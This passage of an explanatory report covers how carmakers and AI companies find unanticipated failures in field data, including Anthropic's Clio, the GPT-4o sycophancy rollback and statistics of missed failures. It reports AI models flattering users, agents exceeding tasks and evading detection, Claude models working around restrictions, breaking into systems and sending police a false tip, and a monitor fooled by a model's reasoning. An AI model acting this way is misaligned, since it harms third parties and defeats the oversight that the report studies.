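| 1 billion miles | 0.9% | 59% |

These are upper limits on the chance of obtaining a clip, since an upload trigger must also respond to the encounter.

Road-user groups have proposed stricter limits. One suggestion, reported in the CNIL's *Réunion avec les acteurs de la société civile* (2025), was to let cameras film continuously but keep only the last 30 seconds when there is an impact. Under that rule, a car would keep no footage of a takeover, a near miss or an illegal pass of a school bus. One of the groups, PURR, did not object to companies using raw images to train models as long as they comply with the GDPR.

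Deletion also prevents engineers from searching old data for a condition they have only just recognised. Carmakers said they need to keep data for several years to develop their algorithms. The EDPB's guidelines acknowledge that machine learning may require large amounts of data over a long period, but they mention this in a passage about the risk of excessive collection.

A company can avoid some of this loss by keeping the video in the car and requesting a clip only when it has a reason. But the car's memory is limited, so the clip may be gone before anyone asks for it.

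A car could also send its perception network's features, which are lists of numbers, instead of images. Features take up less space, and a person cannot read them directly. However, an engineer cannot look at them to see what the car missed, and like Tesla's small classifiers, they share the network's blind spots. They may still count as personal data if somebody can link them to a person.

In federated learning, the car trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting weights to a server. In the simplest version, the server averages the weights from all K cars:

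new weights = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_Kw_K) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K),

where n is the number of training examples on each car and w its weights. If 10,000 cars have equal amounts of data and only one has encountered a new condition, that car contributes one ten-thousandth of the average. More fundamentally, the car needs a correct label to learn from. If its software missed a pedestrian and nobody reviews the video, the car has no label to show that anyone was there. Federated learning can therefore help with errors that the car can recognise for itself, such as a wrong prediction of another car's path, but it gives engineers little help in discovering an unknown condition.

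### Duties to monitor vehicles in service

Vehicle-safety law requires manufacturers to keep looking for problems after they sell a car. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated driving systems, requires them to monitor these systems in service and report safety-relevant occurrences. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, has similar requirements, and UN Regulation 171 extends monitoring and reporting to Level 2 driver assistance. The Level 2 rules have mattered more in Europe since 10 April 2026, when the Netherlands became the first EU country to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s FSD rollout in Europe runs into the regulator scepticism*.

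These duties can be reconciled with the GDPR, at least in part, because a legal obligation is a basis for processing personal data. This basis covers only the processing that the obligation makes necessary. A manufacturer that must report a collision has a strong argument for keeping video of it. The argument for keeping a million hours of video of uneventful driving is much weaker, even though some of it may show pedestrians whom the software failed to detect, without consequence.

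The monitoring rules do not specify how much video is enough. The recorder that Regulation 157 requires, for example, logs events such as activation and takeover requests, which show when the system handed over control but not what was on the road.

Privacy regulators have not settled whether a manufacturer may keep ordinary driving video in case it contains an unknown condition. France's regulator, the CNIL, proposed to exclude from its workshops on vehicle cameras any cameras and purposes that specific regulations already govern (*Compte rendu du premier atelier de travail sur les caméras embarquées*, 2025). The workshops therefore concentrated on voluntary uses, including improving driver assistance. A manufacturer that wants to keep ordinary video for this purpose still has to justify it mainly through consent and legitimate interest.

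## Language models: searching usage data for unanticipated failures

Companies that run language models, the software behind chatbots, also find that people use their products in ways nobody tested. They get the data more easily than carmakers do, because a chatbot usually runs on the company's own servers. The company already holds the conversations and needs no upload trigger. The difficulties are volume and privacy, since users send millions of messages a day and many are personal.

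Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a method for searching usage data. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups conversations and summarizes each group, so that analysts can look for patterns without reading the conversations. The paper says that tests before release "can only test for issues we think to look for", and Koopman makes the same complaint about simulators and test tracks.

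### How Clio works

1. **Sampling.** Clio takes a random sample of conversations, for example one million.
2. **Extracting attributes.** Software records several attributes of each conversation. It counts simple ones, such as the number of turns, while a language model writes others, such as a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted.
3. **Clustering.** Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into k clusters, often thousands of them.
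4. **Describing.** A language model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
5. **Building a hierarchy.** The software arranges the clusters under broader headings.
6. **Exploring.** Analysts browse a map of the clusters and can colour it by another attribute, such as the language or the share of requests that Claude refused.

The k-means algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each list to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats. It tries to make this total as small as possible:

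|x₁ − c₁|² + … + |xₙ − cₙ|²,

where xᵢ is the list for conversation i and cᵢ is the centre of its cluster.

Clio can find patterns that nobody specified because its clusters don't have to be named in advance. But how it groups conversations depends on which attribute someone chooses. If the summary covers only what the user asked for, conversations with right and wrong answers to the same question end up in the same cluster. Engineers looking for the model's errors would need an attribute that describes the answer or the user's reaction to it.

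A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. Nearly all of that paid for the second step, in which a model reads every conversation in full.

### Privacy thresholds

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. A model leaves private details out of both the conversation summaries and the cluster descriptions. The software discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes clusters that still contain private information.

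Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy layers on 5,000 conversations, using a model to judge whether a text could identify a person or a small group. About 10% of the raw conversations contained such information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The judging model was 98% accurate on a test set with invented private details. These results are not a mathematical guarantee, and outside researchers have since studied how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026).

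Anthropic applies the privacy thresholds when it uses Clio to study how people use Claude, but not when it uses Clio to enforce its rules. When searching for abuse, it drops the minimum cluster size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts.

### What the accuracy tests measured

To test the whole pipeline, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, against 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, it placed 84% correctly. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid writing about such subjects, which also lowered the quality of the test data.

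People checked the individual steps on real conversations and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. In most of the errors, the summary of a long conversation left out some of the requests. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

However, the 94% figure is weak evidence that Clio can find unknown patterns. Clio formed the small clusters by itself, but the researchers gave it the 20 topics and had it assign each cluster to one. Each topic also had nearly 1,000 conversations. When Clio had to generate the broad topics too, the researchers judged the results only by inspection. Most were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics ended up under a heading that combined complex topics with troubleshooting technology.

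### A pattern visible only across accounts

Clio identified a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Anthropic staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. A reviewer reading the conversations one at a time would have had no reason to flag any of them, because no single conversation broke the company's rules. Similarly, a reviewer can tell little from one Waymo car passing a school bus about whether a software update has made such events more common.

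Anthropic also ran Clio after high-risk launches. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of sessions that used this ability because it doubted it had foreseen every problem. Tamkin and colleagues report that staff refined their safeguards and acted against some accounts, but the paper does not describe any specific problem that Anthropic had not foreseen.

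Anthropic has also used conversation data to find errors in its classifiers for harmful conversations, a method similar to comparing onboard and offboard perception. A larger model scored 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, and analysts looked for clusters where its scores differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

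The larger model's scores agreed well with human scores on 200 conversations (a correlation of 0.84). Like the offboard comparison, though, this method misses failures that neither model detects.

Most of these findings concern what users did. A carmaker searching for perception failures wants to know what its own software got wrong. The paper contains less about errors of that kind, and the closest match is the classifier errors.

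### Rare failures

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case, because it reports only patterns across many conversations. How rare a pattern it can report depends on the minimum number of conversations required, for which *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 as an example. In a sample of one million, a pattern would then have to occur at least once in 20,000 conversations to be reported. A pattern that occurs once in a million would need a sample of about 50 million, at a cost of roughly $24,000, and the algorithm would still have to group all 50 cases together.

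Dropping the threshold helps only partly, because k-means assigns every conversation to some cluster. If one very strange conversation is grouped with 100 ordinary ones, the cluster's description won't reflect it. A novelty score would do better because it ranks conversations individually, but it would bring back the problem of false alarms.

### Later studies and other logs

Anthropic has since measured specific harms in 1.5 million Claude conversations. The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing* reports that the most common severe pattern, found in about one conversation in 1,300, was Claude giving false information that the user believed. In about one in 6,000, Claude wrote a complete script for a decision and the user followed it word for word. At those rates, the sample would contain about 1,150 cases of believed false information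 and 250 of followed scripts. Logs are better evidence of what Claude wrote than of what users believed or did afterwards, so the rates depend on how the researchers inferred those beliefs and actions.

OpenAI has studied emotional use of its chatbot, ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum, links to that work, including a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab.

Researchers without access to company logs can use public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI models. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people compare models. Academic groups have used such collections to study, for instance, how often people disclose private information. But when Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both, they found a markedly different mix of uses from Claude's. WildChat had many requests to write prompts for an image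 generator, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test a model's limits. A failure common among a company's customers could be almost absent from either dataset.

When a language model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, the log also records its actions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases from 2026, includes 25 in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and tried to avoid detection. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence, and the catalogue concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That conclusion is somewhat circular, because an agent that did erase its evidence would be less likely to be catalogued.

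Anthropic already monitors such logs automatically. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarizes its findings for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. In a billion outputs, that could still be up to 100,000 attempts.

### A failure that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

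The company had tested the update in several ways, which it describes in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Evidence before release | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good | No test measured flattery |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Users may prefer an answer that agrees with them |
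| Expert testers | Some thought the behaviour felt slightly off | They did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style |

OpenAI released the update despite testers' unease because the data showed a positive response from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

A thumbs-down is a noisy label, like a driver takeover. Ratings have a worse problem, which is that users may like some failures, such as flattery, whereas a driver has good reason to object when the car heads for an obstacle.

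Suppose users approve of 80% of ordinary answers from both the old version of a model and a new, more flattering one, and one conversation in ten comes from somebody seeking validation. If the old version gets 60% approval in those conversations and the flattering one gets 90%, overall approval rises from 78% to 81%. A larger trial would only make the company more certain of its mistaken conclusion that the flattering version is better.

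In OpenAI's early assessment, ratings also helped cause the behaviour. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its training signals, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback for two days after the release and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Field signals had not stopped the release, but they contributed to the quick withdrawal. This may be because users complained in words after the release, and complaints can describe problems that ratings cannot record.

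OpenAI then made several changes to its process:

- It began adding tests for flattery to the checks before each release.
- It committed to blocking a release over problems of behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the trial numbers look good.
- It planned an optional early phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it directly.
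- It promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

In ISO 21448 terms, the tests for flattery address a scenario that has moved from unknown to known. Giving more weight to testers' impressions is more likely than those tests to help with the next unknown scenario. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance before April but had not yet made that research part of its release process.

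### When nothing later settles the answer

Users give another signal when they rephrase a question. Like a driver's takeover, rephrasing is ambiguous, because the model may have misunderstood a clear question or the user may have noticed that the question was unclear. Users who believe a false answer leave without rephrasing, so this signal does not reveal those failures.

Offboard perception relies on later frames, and conversations seldom contain anything like them. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice, the log doesn't show the consequences, which Tamkin and colleagues list among Clio's basic limits. Programming is a partial exception, because a user may paste in an error message from the model's code. A larger model can reread the whole conversation and judge the answer, but it must rely on its own knowledge and may make the same mistake.

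### Late discovery in Anthropic's own logs

Logs of an agent's actions are better evidence than conversations because they record what the software did. Even so, Anthropic took months to find some serious cases. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet.

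That search left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while preparing material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken people more than 25,000 hours at ten seconds each.

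The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but even after finding all four, the search's true hit rate could be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. The test was also easy, because Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like.

A reviewing model can also be misled by the log it reads. Anthropic tested monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the most worrying of the first three incidents. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Separate monitors that run live and can block an action reliably caught such behaviour.

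In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported a milder group of cases. Claude had exploited basic software flaws, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data and its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal practical impact.

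In one case, Claude's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up witness account. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police page was arguably the triggering condition, and the gap in the instructions was an insufficiency of specification, much like the omission of jaywalkers from Uber's design.

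Anthropic found the submission in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know of the tip until Anthropic told them in October, because the website had marked it as spam. They therefore had no reason to complain. A car might have overwritten the evidence within an hour. Anthropic's log survived, but no person or monitor picked out the relevant entry for ten weeks.

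Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches these actions. Waymo similarly kept its cars off freeways before it had a fix. Anthropic's restriction prevents further harm from its tests, but while it lasts, the tests will produce no new evidence of how Claude behaves on real websites.

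## What the collection methods miss: selection bias

Carmakers can seldom go back and trace a perception failure, because most of what a car's sensors record never leaves the car. A failure has to pass several stages before an engineer sees it, and the failures that pass may differ from the rest, which statisticians call selection bias.

### From 1,000 failures to 32

The chance that a failure reaches an engineer is a product:

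P(software running) × P(flagged, if running) × P(uploaded, if flagged) × P(labelled correctly, if uploaded).

In a hypothetical example, a fleet meets 1,000 situations in a month in which its perception software would fail. The software is running in 40% of them (400). An upload trigger responds to 20% of those (80), and the cars upload half of the resulting clips (40). Reviewers or offboard software label 80% of the uploaded clips correctly (32), so engineers see 3.2% of the original 1,000 situations.

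That average can hide a type of failure that the upload triggers never catch. Suppose half of the 1,000 failures are flickering detections, of which the triggers catch 40%, and the other half are steady, confident misses, of which they catch none. Engineers still receive 32 clips, but all of them show flicker. If the company pays for enough bandwidth to upload every flagged clip, engineers receive 64 clips, and all of those show flicker too.

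### Failures with no chance of entering a record

Each kind of record has its own gap of this sort.

| Record | What must happen for a failure to enter it | A failure that cannot enter it |
|---|---|---|
| Clips from upload triggers | A rule or classifier on the car responds | A steady, confident miss that matches no rule |
| Onboard and offboard comparison | The offboard system detects what the car missed | An object that both systems miss |
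| Uncertainty and novelty scores | The model's output or features look unusual | An odd object that produces the same features as empty road |
| Driver takeovers | A driver acts | Any failure in a car without a driver |
| Near misses selected by motion | The car brakes or swerves hard | A pedestrian jumps clear of a car that does not react |
| Recall filings | The company decides there is a safety defect | A weakness that the company fixed in a routine update |
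| California's disengagement reports | Automated mode ends during a test | A failure in commercial service |
| Federal crash reports | A crash happens and the company learns of it | A failure without a crash |
| Clusters of chatbot conversations | Enough users meet the same problem | A single extreme case |

A company that combines several methods misses only the failures that none of them catches, but such failures are easy to imagine. For example, a car could pass a person sitting on the kerb while its software reports with high confidence that nothing is there. The person doesn't move, so the car has no reason to brake and the driver has no reason to take over. The camera and radar detection systems agree because neither detects the person. The offboard system may also miss the person, since Waymo's 2021 design missed sitting pedestrians.

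If one such person in 1,000 is sitting in the car's path, the fleet will drive past about 1,000 of them, on average, before the failure affects anyone, and the first record of the failure could be a crash.

The standard's suggestions for field monitoring do not close this gap. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, they include monitoring for emergency reactions, unexpected takeovers and minimal risk conditions, which are safe states such as a stop at the roadside. A confident miss need not lead to any of these events.

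Anomaly detectors are meant to find what rules miss, but most of them use a fixed definition of normal, as Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Big Data to Fast Data*. Either experts set this definition or the detector learns it from past data, and it doesn't change while the car drives. A scene that resembles the past data therefore counts as normal, even if perception fails in it.

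### Correcting for failures that are recorded too seldom

Failures that a company records seldom, but sometimes, are less of a problem. If engineers know the chance π that a failure of a given kind enters the record, they can count each recorded one as 1/π failures. For m recorded failures,

estimated total = 1/π₁ + 1/π₂ + … + 1/πₘ.

These inverse-probability weights can correct for drivers who switch the system off in bad weather. The figures below are invented, on the assumption that the company records every failure that happens with the system on.

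| | Ordinary weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 95 million | 5 million |
| Share of miles with the system on | 40% | 4% |
| Failures per million miles with the system on | 1 | 10 |
| Failures recorded | 38 | 2 |
| Weight | 2.5 | 25 |
| Weighted failures | 95 | 50 |

The weighted total estimates how many failures there would have been if the software had driven all 100 million miles. Rain accounts for about a third of that total but 5% of the recorded failures.

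Large weights make the estimate imprecise. Two recorded failures are compatible with an expected number from 0.24 to 7.2 at 95% confidence, so the weighted figure of 50 could be from 6 to about 180. The method also assumes that rainy miles driven with the system on resemble those driven with it off, but they may not, because drivers are likely to switch it off in the worst rain.

If every driver switches the system off in snow, π is zero, so the weight 1 ÷ π is undefined and there are no recorded failures to multiply by it. Only a change in collection can help, such as running perception in shadow mode while people drive through snow.

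### Who drives, and where

Company data also depend on which owners agree to uploads. A company can correct for differences in age or home region between owners who agree and those who refuse if it knows what those differences are, but it can't correct for differences it never measured, such as how cautiously each group drives.

Research data have the same weakness. *Robust and Efficient Bayesian Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (2022) describes driver selection for SHRP 2, the large naturalistic driving study, as a mixture of convenience and quota sampling. Researchers took willing people and filled quotas, so the drivers were not a random sample of the public. Participants also had to let staff into their cars every four to six months to exchange hard drives.

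Some selection biases are well understood. The Crash Injury Research and Engineering Network, a US programme, studies severely injured occupants at selected trauma centres. These centres are in urban areas and tend to recruit people with worse injuries and newer cars, according to *Robust Model-based Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (2022), which analyses 2,104 of the network's cases. Statisticians can adjust for these characteristics if they know how common each one is among all crashes.

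A check for selection bias can miss differences between the groups it compares. *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022) trained a detector on drives with wheel-speed data, then applied it to drives with only phone data. The two groups' hard-braking rates on individual stretches of road correlated above 0.5 in all five regions tested, and the paper concludes that there was no meaningful bias. But a correlation shows only that both groups tended to brake hard on the same roads, and it would be just as high if one group braked hard twice as often everywhere.

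Robotaxi companies choose their own cities and routes, so their data can miss conditions found elsewhere. Motional first encountered pedestrians with surfboards when it expanded to Santa Monica, and Waymo learns nothing new about how its cars handle closed freeway lanes while it keeps them off freeways. These gaps do little harm while the cars stay where the company has data, but they matter once it expands. Customers' cars aren't confined this way, since an owner can drive to a new region without telling the manufacturer.

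Crash data add a further distortion because they usually exist only if an accident happened, as *Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer* (2018) points out. This can create false links between causes. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 drives, 1,000 have sun glare, 1,000 have a distracted driver, and 100 have both. Either one always causes a crash, and nothing else does. Of the 1,000 crashes with glare, 10% involve a distracted driver, but all 900 crashes without glare do. An engineer with only the crash reports might conclude that drivers pay more attention in glare, although glare has no effect on attention in this example.

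### Good–Turing: the chance that the next event is new

ISO 21448 provides no way to calculate how many hazardous scenarios exist, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*. Statisticians have two ways to estimate what a search has missed, and each estimates something different.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure is of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of failures recorded. If a company has recorded 5,000 failures and 40 types appear only once, the estimate is 40 ÷ 5,000, or 0.8%. Each of those 40 failures would be of a new type if the company had recorded only the other 4,999, so their share of the records estimates how often a failure is of a new type.

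At 0.8%, about one failure in 125 should be of a new type. If the 5,000 failures came from 100 million miles, that is one new type per 2.5 million miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would record one about every nine days.

The estimate relies on several assumptions:

- **Future driving resembles past driving.** A new city or software version can bring new types at a different rate.
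- **Events are independent.** If seven cars enter the same badly marked lane closure, the company has seven events but little more information than from one.
- **The company keeps repeats.** In a defect list with one entry per type, every type appears once and the estimate is 100%.
- **Engineers recognise types consistently.** Splitting one type in two can create new types that appear only once.

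Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the method to software releases and describe the estimate as a conservative upper bound, but this is true only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects, the mean estimate after 50 encounters was 8.1% and the true mean was 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of the simulated samples. A company with a single set of data would need to add a margin before treating the result as a bound.

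The estimate also covers only failures that could have entered the record. *STADS* (2018), which uses the same statistics for automated software testing, limits its guarantee to "detectable" vulnerabilities. In the example, 0.8% is the chance that the next *recorded* failure is new. If none of the collection methods can record a confident miss of a sitting pedestrian, the figure would be the same however often such misses happened.

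### How finely to divide the types

The result can change greatly with the definition of a type. Engineers may treat "missed pedestrian with umbrella" as one type or divide it by lighting, rain and posture. *Blind-Spot Mass* shows the effect on data from wearable sensors, where adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement turned 14 activities into 78 states. With still finer definitions, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. Few of those states have enough examples to support a judgement about reliability, although some have been observed.

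In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used drone recordings of German highways to study how many scenarios a dataset must contain before engineers can be 95% confident that it includes every category above a certain frequency. A neural network sorted three-second scenes into categories. The team then added a hypothetical new category and simulated random draws until every category had appeared.

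| Frequency of the new category | Scenarios needed, 64 categories | Scenarios needed, 253 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 296,292 |

When the new category is much rarer than the others, the number of draws needed is about three times the average interval between its occurrences, as with miles and triggering conditions. With 253 categories, some of the existing ones are probably rarer than 1 in 1,000, so the draws have to continue until those appear too.

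The team balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common, so the numbers don't directly describe real highway traffic. Each scene consists only of the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so no amount of data could produce a category for glare or for a mattress on the road. Roßberg and colleagues similarly criticize methods based on preset tags, which cannot detect scenarios that the tags do not cover.

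One advantage of a preset list is that engineers can name the classes missing from their data. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving, about 1,100 hours, into predefined classes. In one simplified version, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained three quarters of the segments. In the full version, 3,702 classes never appeared, which the paper describes as too many to analyse in detail.

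### Capture–recapture: how many types there are

The second estimate compares two lists, like Tesla's and the police's crash records in an earlier example. In general,

total ≈ types found by the first × types found by the second ÷ types found by both.

If one method finds 60 types of failure, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. The two methods together found 80 types, so about 20 remain. Biologists use the same formula to count animals by marking and recapturing them, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that others have used it to count software faults. To apply it, a company must record every method that found each failure. If engineers close a case after the first method flags it, they can't count the overlap.

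The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If there are 1,000 types but 900 of them are confident misses that neither method can find, the two lists would not change and the formula would still give 100. The estimate can also be too high. If one method works mainly by day and the other mainly at night, they might share only five types, and the estimate would be 60 × 50 ÷ 5 = 600.

Both lists also have to cover the same kind of event. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) notes that California requires test companies to report crashes with property damage of any amount, so its list includes many extremely minor ones. The federal list now omits many of those. The two lists would therefore share few minor crashes, and an estimate based on that overlap could overstate the number missing from both.

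Researchers have applied a related idea to car sensors. If several sensors view the same area, their agreements and disagreements can be used to estimate each sensor's error rate without labelling the scene. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (2021) tested such a method on real driving data from five overlapping sensors. Its estimates were of the same order of magnitude as those based on detailed lidar and human labels.

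Correlated errors are the main difficulty. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German paper on verifying perception, include a correlation ρ in their model. If each of two sensors misses a share p of objects, the chance that the second misses an object that the first has missed is

p + ρ(1 − p).

If each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians and their misses are uncorrelated, the chance that one sensor misses a pedestrian the other has missed is 1%. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is 10.9%. Among 100,000 pedestrians, both sensors would then miss 109, but the capture–recapture estimate would be about eight.

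Berk and colleagues list measuring this correlation among the unsolved problems. Using different sensors does not guarantee that it is small. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) gave neural networks views of three-dimensional digits from different directions and concluded that independent errors cannot be assumed. The paper acknowledges that its results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

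### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct remedy is to save some clips at random and have people review them. The random selection has to happen in the car, because the upload triggers have already filtered uploaded clips. If each car saves one in every 10,000 ten-second clips, a clip of an object the perception system misses throughout has the same small chance of being saved as a clip of one it detects on and off.

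When reviewers find no failure in n clips, they can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The formula is the one for road tests, with clips in place of miles:

upper bound ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

At any higher rate, the probability of at least one failure would have been above 95%. The figures in the table are based on an assumed one minute of careful review per clip.

| Clips reviewed, no failure found | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Review time |
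|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 50,000 hours |

Fifty hours is a short time, but it gives only a loose bound. A fleet that records a million clips' worth of driving a day could still have 1,000 failures daily. Testing a whole vehicle takes far more hours. Berk and colleagues calculate that showing a fatal crash rate below one per billion hours, a target borrowed from civil aviation, would take about two billion hours without such a crash. Their Bayesian method gives a slightly lower figure than the 3 ÷ n rule.

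Random samples are poor at finding rare conditions. If a triggering condition appears in one clip in a million, a sample of 3,000 clips has a 0.3% chance of including it. Random samples are better at exposing common failures that don't set off any flag. Engineers can take more clips from night driving or rain, as long as they weight the results afterwards to correct for the oversampling.

The bound assumes that reviewers notice every failure. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) gives reason to doubt that human labels are complete. It added missing objects to well-known datasets, which increased the number of labelled objects by 5.1% in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and by 60% in KITTI. Part of the KITTI increase probably comes from regions that the original labels marked as "don't care". If reviewers notice only 80% of failures, the bound from 3,000 clips rises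 from 0.1% to 0.125%. If the video is too dark for anyone to see the pedestrian, the chance of finding the failure is zero again.

Clips from the same drive are not independent, so 3,000 clips from ten cars provide less evidence than one clip from each of 3,000 cars. Privacy law is also an obstacle, because a company has to justify keeping video in which nothing seems to have happened.

Engineers can also use a random sample to estimate the share of failures that the other methods catch. If reviewers find 12 failures in the sample and the upload triggers had flagged three of them, the estimated hit rate is 25%. Tesla has never published this rate for its upload triggers, and engineers need it to calculate inverse-probability weights. But with 12 failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

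## How retraining changes what is collected next: feedback loops

An estimate of what a fleet's search misses is valid only while the software and the search stay the same, and retraining changes both. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the data engine, the cycle of collection and retraining, as progressively improving the model and the dataset. The cycle can also hide failures, because each round depends on what the previous round found, on labels from earlier models, and on drivers who are used to the software.

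### Known conditions attract more effort

Some systems, such as the one in *DriveFoundry* (2026), find the next set of failures by testing cases related to earlier ones. This helps engineers finish a repair, but the tests are unlikely to include conditions unrelated to any earlier failure.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in software that sends police where they have previously found crime. Officers find crime only where they go, so what they find seems to confirm the software's predictions. The paper models this with an urn of coloured balls, and the same model fits reviewers who search for perception failures.

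Suppose glare and people carrying ladders cause the same number of failures. An urn holds a red ball for each failure already found that involved glare and a black ball for each that involved a ladder. Every hour, a reviewer draws a ball, searches for failures involving the condition it represents, and puts the ball back. If the search succeeds, the reviewer adds another ball of the same colour.

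The long-run share of effort that goes to glare is random and need not be half. It follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls.

| Finds at the start (glare, ladders) | Average long-run share for glare | Chance that one condition ends up with over 80% of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 3, 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 10, 10 | 50% | 0.3% |

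The finds would not reveal the mistake, since a condition that gets 80% of the effort also supplies about 80% of the finds.

If the conditions differ in frequency, the more common one eventually takes all the effort. With r red and b black balls, and success rates p and q for the two searches, the chance that the next find involves glare is

rp ÷ (rp + bq).

The condition with the higher success rate therefore gets more than its current share of new finds, which raises its share again. Ensign and colleagues show that this happens even with rates of 10% and 11%, but the share can grow very slowly. Ignoring chance, and starting from one find each, the 11% condition would reach 90% of the effort only after more than 30 billion finds. A condition twice as common as the other would get there after about 90. When two conditions are nearly equally common, luck in the first few finds matters much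 more.

The paper proposes discarding finds in proportion to search effort. If glare gets 90% of the searches and ladders get 10%, reviewers count only 10% of the glare finds and 90% of the ladder finds. In simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, the corrected urn models settled near the right shares. A company that records its search hours could instead keep every find and divide the totals by the hours spent searching.

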